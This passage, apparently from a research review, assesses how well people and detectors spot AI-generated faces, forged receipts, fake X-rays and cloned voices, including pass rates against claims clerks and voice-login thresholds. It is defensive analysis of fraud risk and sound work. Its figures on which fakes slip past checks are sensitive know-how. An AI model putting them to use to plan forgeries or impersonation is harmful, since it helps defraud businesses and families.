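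Selection mattered most for the most convincing fakes. When 30% to 50% of viewers had recognized the chosen image as fake, the detection rate for unchosen images from the same prompt was 31 percentage points higher on average. When more than 80% had recognized the chosen image as fake, the gap was only 4 points, because a prompt that reliably produces obvious errors leaves few convincing images to choose from.

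Testing people on hand-picked fakes estimates how convincing a patient attacker's best selections can be, so it is the better guide to a forged receipt or a single false news photograph, where one good picture is enough. Testing them on unselected output measures how convincing the model's output is on average, which is a better guide to what happens when someone floods a website with thousands of unchecked images. Kamali and colleagues regard human selection as a bottleneck for that kind of mass production, though it would matter less if software could pick out the convincing images.

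Hand-picking images can also distort comparisons between generators. People spotted 73% of Firefly's hand-picked portraits and 76% of Midjourney's, which makes Firefly look slightly more realistic. But across all scenes, hand-picking improved Firefly's images by 19.0 points and Midjourney's by 7.8, so Midjourney could easily look more realistic in unselected output.

Researchers also select the real items. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from the human recordings so that they were as clean as the generated ones. This made the comparison fair but removed some of the evidence a listener might use to recognise a person.

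### Time to look, and the quality of the channel

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) used viewing time to measure how realistic generated faces were. The leading face generators were then generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images against another that classifies them as real or fake. The test showed a person a face for half a second, covered it with patterns of noise, and asked whether it was real. The next face appeared more briefly after a run of correct answers and stayed up longer after a mistake. The exposure gradually settled near the shortest time in which the person could still judge reliably, and a longer time meant a more realistic generator.

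A network called StyleGAN scored 363 milliseconds on high-resolution faces. Two older networks, tested on small images, scored about 100 milliseconds, the shortest exposure the test allowed, so the test couldn't rank them. A scale like this also fails when people can't identify a fake however long they look, because there is no exposure time to report. Zhou and colleagues offered a simpler version that gives people unlimited time and measures the share of wrong answers. Their images were a random sample of each network's output, unlike the main set that Kamali and colleagues used.

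Kamali and colleagues varied viewing time too, but as a condition that affects people's judgement and not as a score for the generator:

| Viewing time | Generated images correctly identified | Generated images on which people did no better than chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |

Giving viewers unlimited time did not reduce the figures in the last column any further. Accuracy on real photographs levelled off at 77% with five seconds of viewing. Longer viewing helped most with functional flaws, which makes sense if they tend to be in the background. For one image, the share of viewers who recognised it as generated rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty. An insurance assessor can therefore detect a generated picture that is above the perceptual threshold for someone scrolling through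 a feed.

The StyleGAN results also give a rough idea of how much low resolution affects people's ability to spot generated faces. With unlimited time, evaluators misjudged 27.6% of faces that were 1,024 pixels wide and 50.7% of faces that were 64 pixels wide, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The two versions of the generator had learned from different collections of photographs, so resolution may not account for the whole difference. Small profile pictures show faces at about 64 pixels wide, a size at which evaluators already could not tell a 2019 generator's faces from real ones.

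*Dynamic texture analysis for detecting fake faces in video sequences* (2020) notes that heavy video compression similarly makes both people and software worse at detection. Its own detector's performance fell by about 20 percentage points, to near 70%. A study that shows people crisp, full-size clips may therefore overestimate how well they would spot a fake video that several messaging apps have compressed in turn.

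### People who don't expect a fake

Almost everyone in these studies knew that some of the items were fake, whereas fraud victims get no such warning. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) likewise notes that people browsing online judge a picture in a fraction of a second and seldom suspect that it is AI-generated.

Lewis and colleagues tested whether people notice a deepfake when nobody has warned them about it. They showed British participants five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips, and another saw four genuine clips and a well-made deepfake. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 32.9% of the group that saw the deepfake said yes, compared with 34.1% of the group that saw only genuine clips. With about 360 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 7 percentage points, so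 a few viewers in a hundred might have noticed the fake, but not many more.

The third group was warned that at least one video was a deepfake, and then saw the same videos as the second group. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this figure, but it understates people's ability because participants who chose the deepfake and also suspected a genuine video were counted as having failed. Slightly more than half of the group selected a single video, and about two in five of those people chose the deepfake, twice as many as random guessing would produce.

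The warning therefore brought out an ability that the second group hadn't used, but it also led to many false accusations. A simple explanation from signal detection theory is that a warning makes people readier to answer "fake", though it may do little to improve their ability to tell fakes from real media. In the earlier table, the viewer who flags 80% of fakes and the one who flags 17% have the same d-prime. If people behave like the first viewer in a laboratory and like the second at work, a study could report that they catch 80% of fakes when a fraudster would get 83% past them. Inattention probably lowers d-prime as well, which would widen the gap.

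The experiment used one professionally made deepfake of a celebrity saying nothing important. People might be more suspicious of a strange request for money than of a harmless interview, or the urgency of the request might leave them less time for doubt. The experiment also tested only video, so it doesn't show how someone would respond to an unexpected phone call. Erscoi and Kinnunen tried to change listeners' expectations by describing the audio either as promising new technology or as the work of a malicious group. The description had no clear overall effect on accuracy, but both sets of listeners had already been told to listen for artificial speech.

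### Why "no better than chance" can mislead

Many studies conclude that people can't tell real from fake because their results were "not significantly above chance". This means only that the results wouldn't be surprising if people were guessing. People may have no ability to tell the difference, or the study may have been too small to detect it. If someone's true accuracy is 55% and they judge 100 images, the chance of a result significantly above 50% is only about 13%.

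*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) found that most earlier research on video had too few participants to give precise estimates, and that only one study reported calculating in advance how many it needed. Some papers still draw sweeping conclusions. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recorded brain activity and eye movements as people watched real and fake videos. It found no significant difference between the two and concluded that high-quality deepfakes get past both conscious and subconscious defences. The result could also mean that the difference was too small for the experiment to detect. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners failed to tell cloned voices from real ones, yet after brief training their brains responded differently to the two.

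*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports average accuracy below chance for recordings of scam calls. If a score is too far below chance to be bad luck, listeners must be responding to a real difference between human and generated voices but misinterpreting it, for example by taking hesitations as proof of a human speaker. Such a score is therefore not evidence that the voices are indistinguishable either. The misinterpretation helps a scammer more than indistinguishability would, but listeners could in principle learn to correct it.

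An equivalence test is the proper way to show that people can't tell real media from fake. Researchers first decide what level of ability is too small to matter, say a d-prime between −0.3 and 0.3. (An unbiased viewer with a d-prime of 0.3 gets 56% right.) They then test whether the data rule out values outside that range, usually by checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. A small, noisy study has a wide interval and fails the test, so it can't be used to claim that real and fake are indistinguishable.

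Two experiments by Lavan and colleagues led to opposite conclusions from almost the same result. In the first, listeners' average d-prime for cloned voices was 0.10, which was not significantly above zero (p = 0.100), and Lavan and colleagues concluded that listeners had no ability to tell clones from humans. In the second, it was 0.13, which was significant (p = 0.018). Based on the published averages and spreads, the 90% intervals run from about 0.00 to 0.20 and from 0.04 to 0.22. Both results would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 and fail one with a margin of 0.1. The sensible conclusion from either is that listeners could hear very little difference.

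Choosing the margin means judging consequences, and researchers should do it before they see the data. For many kinds of fraud, whether people can tell fakes from real media would make no practical difference, because the fraud can be profitable even when most fakes fail.

The same confusion affects the best-known summary of the field, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), which combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. Because the interval includes 50%, Diel and colleagues describe detection as not significantly above chance. Their preprint, titled *As good as chance*, went further and described performance as "consistently at chance level" in every medium. Yet the interval for audio ran from 38% to 83%, which is compatible with listeners being worse than chance or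 quite good. The choice of statistic also mattered, since pooling odds ratios instead of accuracy gave a result equivalent to 39%, which is below chance.

A newer meta-analysis found nearly the same average accuracy but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. Accuracy was 56.1%, significantly above chance, and people did better on real faces than on fake ones. Together, the two reviews suggest that people in a typical experiment have a slight ability to detect fakes. Training and other help raised accuracy to 62% in the review of faces and 65% in the broader one.

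Neither average describes any particular generator. Stockner and colleagues found large differences between studies, related to publication year, the type of deepfake and how participants gave their answers. An average of 56% could come from fakes that are all slightly detectable, or from a mixture of obvious fakes and ones that nobody can spot.

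## Images: from faces to forged documents

Detection rates vary between studies partly because image generators became convincing at different subjects in different years, starting with faces. StyleGAN2, a face generator from the chip company Nvidia, had an unusually narrow task. It learned from 70,000 high-resolution portraits, which contained hardly any lettering, and produced more of the same. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, asked people to tell its faces from real ones and found that their accuracy was close to chance. People also rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones, as Lancaster University reported in *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. Both results matter for fake social media profiles and romance scams, where a small portrait supports a story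 told in text.

### Faces that look more real than photographs

Psychologists call it hyperrealism when people judge generated faces to be real more often than photographs of actual people. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, tested for it in younger and older adults at the University of Florida. They gathered 160 photographs and 160 StyleGAN2 faces and replaced every background with plain grey. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and saw 40 faces of each kind. They saw each face for three seconds, then had three more seconds to rate how likely it was to be real. The analysis of the ratings included 147 people.

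| Age group | Participants | Average rating of photographs | Average rating of generated faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 37 | 61 | 52% likely to be real | 54% |
| 60 to 89 | 86 | 52% | 63% |

Older adults trusted the generated faces more than younger adults did, but they didn't trust photographs more, so a general habit of answering "real" can't explain the difference.

In the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why*, Natalie Ebner, who led the study, said that people are "actually worse than just guessing". That fairly describes the older group, but the younger group's difference is only two or three percentage points and could depend on the faces the researchers happened to use. They drew the photographs at random but picked the generated faces by hand from a much larger pool, leaving out any with obvious flaws. Their statistical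 model also allowed for differences between participants but not between faces.

In the 126 participants with usable scans, the anterior insula, a region involved in noticing untrustworthy faces, was less active when they looked at generated faces. It was also less active for faces they rated as more real. The scans can't show whether lower insula activity makes a face seem real or merely accompanies that judgement. They also don't explain the age difference, since insula activity didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

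Miller (2023) suggests that averageness explains hyperrealism, the tendency to judge generated faces to be real more often than real ones. Generators tend to produce the most common features of their training photographs, so their faces tend to look typical, and people find typical faces familiar. But *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no hyperrealism in faces from diffusion models, the type behind most current image generators. People judged real faces to be real more often than generated ones and found the real faces less distinctive, the reverse of what Miller's explanation predicts.

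The choice of faces, as well as the generator, may explain the different result. Miller's study used only White faces, while the diffusion study also included Black, East Asian and South Asian ones. Washburn and colleagues mention a reanalysis of Nightingale and Farid's data that found hyperrealism for White faces but not for others. Hyperrealism may therefore be limited to one family of generators, and perhaps to one group of faces, so a generator that becomes realistic enough won't necessarily produce it.

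### Current portraits

Newer portraits mostly come from general-purpose generators, which also generate the background, such as an airport or restaurant. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão took captions from real photographs of men and women, ran each caption through Midjourney v7 several times and kept the most realistic results. In an online game, 165 people completed 233 rounds of 20 images and classified 53.8% of the images correctly. They labeled 52% of the generated images and 44% of the photographs as AI-generated, which gives a d-prime of about 0.2.

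Despite the title, the score is slightly above chance, and with so many answers the difference is unlikely to be luck. Pavão kept only hard cases, but accuracy on individual images still ranged from 26% to 87%. Kamali and colleagues' participants caught 76% of images from 2024 generators, but the researchers selected their images differently, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much generators improved in between.

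Pavão's players did better when they took longer, and correct answers outnumbered wrong ones most clearly after about 15 seconds. But in an experiment on pictures of damaged goods, described below, the slowest answers were the least accurate, probably because people spent longer on the images they couldn't decide about. When people choose their own viewing time, the effect of looking longer gets mixed up with the difficulty of the picture.

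These were all pictures of strangers. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, reported the same difficulty with people the viewers knew by sight. This matters for impersonation because knowing someone's face may not help a viewer recognise a fake picture of them.

### Lettering, layout and editing

A receipt or identity card needs the correct words in the right places. Image generators still garbled text in 2024, but by 2025 OpenAI was advertising reliable lettering. By October 2026, according to Wu and colleagues, Alibaba was also advertising document-style page layouts in several languages, and Google's Nano Banana Pro could render text in images at 4K resolution. These descriptions come from the developers, and accuracy still varies with the script, text size and layout.

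The ability to edit images may matter as much as the ability to render text in them. A user can fix one wrong digit on a fake receipt without changing the rest of the picture, or start from a photograph of a genuine document. In April 2026, journalists at two Chinese news outlets, ThePaper and Jiemian News, tested edits that replaced the portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents. They also examined a fabricated notice of an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company had dissolved. Their tests show that current tools can make such changes, but did not measure how many of the results would pass a check. Vinogradov's inspection of generated identity papers suggests that a document examiner would still reject many of them.

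Reliable figures on real forgeries are scarce. Entrust, which sells identity verification, reported that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024. Wu and colleagues point out that this often-quoted figure covers only fraud that one company caught among its own customers, and that it doesn't separate AI from ordinary photo editing. The figure also predates the generators with reliable lettering, so it can't measure their effect.

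Official guidance is more careful but contains less data. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales explains how invoice fraudsters combine a supplier's hacked correspondence with altered payment details. An image generator could produce the false invoice, but such warnings don't link actual cases to a named image model.

The evidence on refund fraud comes mostly from press reports. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites reports that customers sent pictures altered with AI to show rotten or damaged goods in order to get refunds. The shopping platforms said they couldn't tell whether AI had altered the images. This is a reason to distrust low counts of forgery, since a business can't count the fakes it doesn't recognise.

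### Photographs offered as evidence

Tan and colleagues then tested how well people recognise such pictures. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes and insurance claims, including dented cars, spoiled food, cracked screens and receipts. GPT-4o wrote a description of each photograph, and six image generators each produced a picture from every description. The researchers kept the first valid result each time.

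The judges were 136 adults recruited online, who did not need forensic training. Each saw ten real and ten generated pictures and knew that some might be fake. They could not zoom in, much like users of many insurers' and online shops' websites. Excluding "unsure" answers, which made up 5% of the total, the judges flagged 65.4% of the generated pictures and 35.8% of the real ones as fake. How well they did depended heavily on which generator made the picture. The d-prime values below compare the detection rate for each generator's pictures with the 35.8% false alarm rate.

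| Image generator | Generated pictures flagged | d-prime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% | 1.84 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% | 1.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | 62.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 0.43 |
| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google) | 48.5% | 0.33 |

People could tell the bottom two generators' fakes from real photographs slightly better than chance, since they flagged about half of the fakes but only 36% of the real photographs. Tan and colleagues call these results indistinguishable from chance, based on the share of fakes flagged. In an even mix of real photographs and fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro, people would have been right about 56% of the time. They accepted just over half of that generator's fakes, which is more worrying for a shop that pays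 refunds based on photographs.

People were worse at telling fake receipts from genuine ones than they were in any of the other nine categories, with a d-prime of about 0.52. They missed only 29% of the generated receipts, one of the lowest rates among the ten categories, but they also rejected 51% of the genuine ones. They missed few fakes because they were more suspicious of all receipts, not because they were better at recognising fake ones.

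No firm could keep a clerk who rejected half of its employees' genuine claims. On the usual bell-curve assumption, a clerk with the same ability as these participants who rejected only 5% of genuine receipts would catch only about 13% of the fakes. The $2,000 fraud from the earlier example broke even at a 2% pass rate, so it would be profitable even at the experiment's 29%, which was measured among people who knew to expect fakes.

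The participants' written reasons help explain the false alarms. People who wrongly rejected real receipts complained about creases that didn't join up, warped paper and uneven alignment, all of which are normal on crumpled thermal paper. They had also looked at the text, so advice to check the lettering wouldn't have helped much. Almost all the reasons were written in Chinese, and the real receipts came from public image collections and web searches, so it isn't clear how familiar the receipts looked to these participants.

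Tan and colleagues gave the same task to four AI models that can interpret images, two from Google and one each from OpenAI and Alibaba, and the models made a different mistake. They never labelled a real photograph as fake, but on average they caught only 44% of the generated pictures and 6% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image. The best model classified 90% of the receipts correctly, compared with 61% for people, so software may be a better second check for receipts than for other photographs.

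Using several models together helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. About 39% of the generated pictures fooled all four, instead of the expected 10% or so. Three detectors built specifically for AI images did worse, and the best caught 9%.

The models' mistakes overlapped less with people's mistakes than with each other's. One generated picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, while one participant objected that nobody would serve burnt food with normal tomatoes. A human check and a software check are therefore more independent of each other than two software checks are, but people and models misjudged the same 15% of the images.

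The experiment left out the customer's history and the rest of the case file, which might expose a fake that looks perfect. The generators date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may produce more convincing pictures.

### X-rays and expert judges

Medical images are one of the few subjects on which researchers have tested whether expertise helps people spot AI-generated images. Tordjman (2026) gave 17 radiologists from six countries 154 X-rays to diagnose without telling them that GPT-4o had made half of them. Seven of the 17 noticed that the set contained AI-generated images. Once they knew, the radiologists correctly classified 75% of the X-rays as real or AI-generated (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%). They got 70% right on a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a specialised medical image generator. The difference between the two sets was not statistically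 significant, so the X-rays from an ordinary chatbot were roughly as hard to spot as those from a purpose-built tool.

Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five generated X-rays escaped detection. If that applies to the GPT-4o set, the radiologists caught about 80% of the fakes and must have mistaken about 30% of the genuine X-rays for fakes to average 75%. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a separate study in which radiologists had similar success with images from a general-purpose model that the researchers had adapted to radiology.

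The radiologists' result before they knew about the fakes is the closest to a real fraud, but it is still an optimistic measure of detection, because any of the 77 fakes in the set could have made them suspicious and an insurance claim might contain only one forged X-ray. The most common giveaways were bones that looked too smooth and grain that was too even, and a compressed or poorly scanned copy might hide both.

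A forged X-ray also has to reach the doctor, so the radiologists' scores don't show how often a fake would change a patient's treatment. Hospitals normally take images from their own scanners and log them, so Wu and colleagues think the main risk comes from images that arrive as patient uploads, outside referrals or messages. An insurer that accepts emailed scans doesn't have the hospital's logs and depends much more on what the picture looks like.

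### Training people to spot generated faces

Most advice on spotting AI faces is a list of flaws, such as odd earrings or a sixth finger. Better generators make those flaws rarer, and a fraudster can discard any picture that has them. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) instead trained 45 people to pay attention to the overall impression a face gives, on qualities that tend to differ between generated and human faces. In earlier studies, for example, people had found generated faces more average, more familiar and less memorable. The researchers did not tell participants how to use these qualities.

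All 45 participants improved on faces that had not appeared in the training. Their average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best of them made almost no mistakes. Their confidence also began to match their accuracy. This is useful in itself, because most people overrate their ability to spot generated faces, according to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). Dawel and colleagues ruled out practice as the cause by having another group take the test twice without training, and they repeated the result online.

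Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an average that nearly doubles must have started at around 50% or lower. The most likely explanation is hyperrealism. Before training, people probably took an average, familiar-looking face as a sign that it was real, and the training taught them to conclude the opposite. They could already see the difference, so a short training could have a large effect.

Dawel and colleagues expect the method to last longer than lists of flaws, because they think these overall differences are inherent to generative AI. But people found faces from diffusion models more distinctive than real ones, which is a serious problem for that argument. Someone who has learned to distrust average-looking faces might do worse on them than an untrained person. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) illustrates the training study with faces from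 StyleGAN3, a successor to the generator that Nightingale and Farid used. The gains are impressive for that family of generators, but a claims department should want to see them repeated on diffusion portraits before paying for the course.

Training on flaws may also be more useful than Dawel and colleagues suggest when they call it largely ineffective. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* found that an easily delivered lesson raised people's performance above chance. It helped ordinary participants about as much as it helped super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces.

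None of this training is meant for documents. For receipts, Tan and colleagues suggest teaching people what ordinary creases, blur and bad printing look like, so they don't mistake these flaws for signs of AI. They haven't tested such a course, and it might reduce false alarms without catching any more fakes. But a clerk who doubted fewer genuine receipts could take each remaining suspicion seriously.

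### The sender, the format and the deadline

Wu and colleagues argue that an image's risk depends on more than its realism. The action it prompts, its apparent sender and the time people have to check it can matter as much. In May 2023, a false photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread as breaking news and coincided with a brief fall in the stock market before official denials had spread. Investors who thought an attack was under way had a reason to act before they examined the picture. A fake photograph of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket also spread that year, but nobody needed to make a decision based on it.

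Where an image appears can also make it more believable. In July 2026, Google added an experimental image generator to Google Earth and withdrew it within a day, after misleading reconstructions made with the tool spread. The same pictures would have had less authority on an anonymous account than on a map people use to see what a place looks like. Similarly, a seal and a reference number make a forged company notice look like routine paperwork, which gets little scrutiny.

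Some generators now search the web before producing an image, so they can put the correct street sign or company logo into a picture of an event that never happened. A careful viewer who checks the sign will find it accurate and may then trust the rest of the picture more.

These cases support the claim that context matters, but they can't show how much, and Wu and colleagues don't present them as measurements. Fact-checkers write about the fakes that spread, so failed attempts with an equally urgent caption or official seal go unrecorded. There is better evidence that realism makes a large difference when the context stays the same. Tan and colleagues showed every picture without a sender, a story or a deadline, and the share of fakes participants accepted still ranged from 7% to 52% depending on the generator.

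## Voice: cloned speech, phone fraud and voice passwords

A fake voice on the phone has to sound human, and if the caller claims to be someone the listener knows, it also has to sound like that person. How much each requirement matters depends on the call.

| Call | Must it sound human? | Must it sound like a particular person? | Must it reply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded message from a politician | Yes | Yes | No |
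| Security alert from a bank | Not always, since real banks use automated voices | No | Usually |
| Relative asking for money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice login | Only if the software checks for synthetic speech | Yes | Depends on the system |

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes recorded calls from January 2024 in which President Biden's cloned voice told tens of thousands of Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The magician who made the recording earned $150 and used ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million.

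### Sounding human and sounding like someone

Barrington and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each test. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from only two recordings each. In the experiment on likeness, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some of the voices were synthetic.

| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers (median listener) |
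| --- | --- |
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |

For the last row, software matched each speaker with the most similar voice among the others, so the 11% roughly estimates how often an impostor with a naturally similar voice would succeed. Cloning raised that to 83%. The clones were still not perfect likenesses, since 59% of listeners accepted every real pair but only 27% accepted every pair that included a clone.

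In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether the voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, a d-prime of about 0.7, so they could hear some difference. But they mistook 39% of the clones for real people even though they were listening for fakes.

These listeners were comparing strangers' voices. A mother knows her son's voice far better than anyone could from a five-second clip, so she might catch a mismatch that they missed. Kramer and colleagues found that knowing a face did little to help people spot a fake picture of it, but that may not be true of voices.

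### Why clones beat invented voices

Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely tell clones from human recordings, with a d-prime of 0.10. The same study also tested generic voices, which ElevenLabs creates from a choice of gender, age and accent instead of copying anyone. Those were much easier to spot, with a d-prime of 1.30. When Lavan and colleagues mixed all three types in one experiment, listeners judged 39% of the generic voices, 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human. (The paper gives a d-prime of 2.93 for the generic voices in that experiment, but these percentages imply about 0.86.)

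A voice cloned from a real person sounds more human than a generic one, probably because the clone picks up that person's accent and rhythm. The generic voices and the clones came from different ElevenLabs tools, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a study that tests only generic voices will probably overestimate how well people can spot clones.

Before learning that any of the voices were artificial, listeners rated the generic voices slightly more trustworthy than the human ones, at 57.9 against 53.8 out of 100. The same listeners could often identify the generic voices as artificial later. A voice can therefore seem trustworthy while it is still well below the perceptual threshold. However, the listeners were rating one sentence about rainbows, so the result doesn't show that they would trust such a voice enough to send money.

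Barrington and colleagues' listeners did much better with clones than Lavan and colleagues' did, probably in part because Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from the real recordings, while Barrington and colleagues left them in. The six clips that every listener in Barrington and colleagues' study judged correctly were all recordings of real people, with audible background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". Lavan and colleagues also gave the cloning software about four minutes of speech per person, which may have produced better clones.

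### What a phone call hides

Both studies played clean recordings, which made the listeners' job easier. A traditional phone line cuts off sound above about 3,400 hertz, including much of the hiss in an "s" or a breath, so listeners don't hear some of the detail that could expose a clone. They can also blame a bad line for anything that sounds odd. Neither study measured how much worse people do over the phone.

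A short call also helps a fraudulent caller. Barrington and colleagues' clips averaged about five seconds, and people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% when the speaker was reading aloud and 77% when answering an open question. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

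It is hard to recognise a cloned voice when the caller seems to be in trouble. A father may not know how his daughter sounds after a car crash, so he may overlook small flaws in the voice. A crying caller also has a reason to say very little, which gives the listener less speech to judge. Barrington and colleagues point out that the listeners in their study gave the voices their full attention, which a frightened parent wouldn't do.

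*Can You Tell It's AI?* cites earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls despite saying they had doubts. Its own experiment used short openings of scam calls, some calm and some urgent. Most listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic. The experiment had only 22 listeners, two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the results may reflect those four voices more than synthetic speech in general.

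Calling back on a known number is a much stronger defence against voice cloning than listening carefully. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, tells people who get texts about unpaid road tolls to contact the toll agency through a number or website they know is real. The same check works when a caller uses a relative's cloned voice, however good the clone is.

### Keeping up a conversation

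On a live call, a clone also has to reply quickly. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, so a caller who pauses for two seconds before every reply soon sounds strange.

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine conversational speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers talked to each system for 20 to 60 seconds, in some cases after asking it to play a part, such as a friend back from a trip to Europe. Another 397 people listened to these recordings, mixed with recordings of two humans talking, and judged whether one of the speakers was a person or a machine. They judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

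The systems did almost as well as people on memory and logic. Their delivery revealed that they were synthetic, because they spoke with an even rhythm, stressed the wrong words, and used hardly any "ums" or breaths. Scripted dialogues read by speech synthesizers fooled listeners more often than most of the live systems did, which suggests that a synthetic voice is harder to pass off as human in live conversation.

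The test favored the systems in some ways. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses, so a slow reply couldn't count against a system, and removed conversations in which a system said it was an AI. But the listeners knew they were looking for machines, and the systems were general-purpose assistants from 2025, not tools built to imitate anyone. Newer systems may well do better. A person can also do the talking while software changes their voice. The timing and the "ums" are then human, so these results are little guide to how convincing such a call would be.

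Even pass rates this low could be enough for a profitable fraud. Someone who believes a voice is human won't necessarily pay, but the fraud may not depend on that belief. *Can You Tell It's AI?* cites controlled experiments in which ViKing, an automated phone caller, got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates.

### Has voice cloning become indistinguishable?

Lyu (2026) wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". According to Lyu, a few seconds of audio are now enough to produce a clone with natural rhythm, emotion, pauses and breathing.

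Cloned voices were already close to indistinguishable from real ones in October 2024, when Lavan and colleagues collected their data, for single sentences read aloud and cleaned of breaths and clicks. Listeners could tell the clones that Barrington and colleagues tested from ordinary recordings, though poorly, with a d-prime of 0.7 (zero would mean they could not tell them apart). The median listener also judged about one clone in six to be a different person from the speaker it copied. The 2025 systems were still easy to distinguish from real speakers in conversation. Lyu, who described real-time interaction as the next step, would probably agree.

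All three teams collected their data before Lyu wrote the article, and cloning kept improving, so their results can't refute a claim about January 2026. But Lyu doesn't report a newer listening test to support that claim. The article says some major retailers receive more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day, but this figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many passed as real. The retailers must also have recognised the calls somehow to count them, perhaps with software or from calling patterns, so the figure is odd evidence that nobody can tell cloned voices from real ones.

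The claim is plausible for a short recorded message in a stranger's voice, but the published experiments don't support it for a relative's voice or a call lasting several minutes.

### Voice passwords

Some banks let customers log in by voice. A program compares the caller's voice with a stored sample and calculates a similarity score. Barrington and colleagues used this kind of score to find similar voices for their experiment. Their software turned each recording into a list of 192 numbers and compared the lists on a scale from −1 to 1. The closest matches between different people averaged 0.6.

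The bank has to choose a cut-off score for accepting callers. A higher cut-off lets in fewer impostors (false acceptances) but turns away more genuine customers (false rejections). As an invented example, suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and each group's scores follow a bell curve. Customers average 80 and clones average 72, both with a standard deviation of 8. Strangers average 45, with a standard deviation of 10.

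| Cut-off | Customers rejected | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 93% |
| 68 | 6.7% | 1.1% | 69% |
| 76 | 31% | 0.1% | 31% |

A bank worried only about strangers might set the cut-off score at 68, which keeps out 99% of them but also rejects one customer in fifteen. That cut-off lets in more than two-thirds of the cloned voices. Raising it to 76 still lets in 31% of the clones and rejects 31% of customers. The closer the clones' scores are to the customers' scores, the less well any cut-off can separate them.

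Published error rates for real systems are scarce. Univaso and San Segundo (2025), in *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, tested a speaker-recognition program that forensic laboratories in Argentina use. They reported an equal error rate of 6% when the program compared genuine recordings with each other and 20% when it compared them with clones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

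The 20% seems to mean that the program matched about 80% of the clones to the people they imitated, at a cut-off where it also wrongly matched 20% of the pairs from different speakers. This assumes the study counted a clone and the person it copied as the same speaker, because its error rate for comparing clones with clones makes no sense otherwise. The test covered only 12 speakers, so a single clone could shift the result by about eight percentage points. The study didn't test a bank login, which may use different software and a stricter cut-off, so the 20% isn't the share of clones that would get past a bank.

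Banks can add a program that looks for signs of synthetic speech, but it also has a cut-off and raises false alarms. A second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, is a better safeguard because a more realistic voice doesn't help a fraudster supply it. OpenAI limited the release of its voice-cloning system, Voice Engine, in 2024 and recommended that banks phase out voice login.

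### What the fraud figures can show

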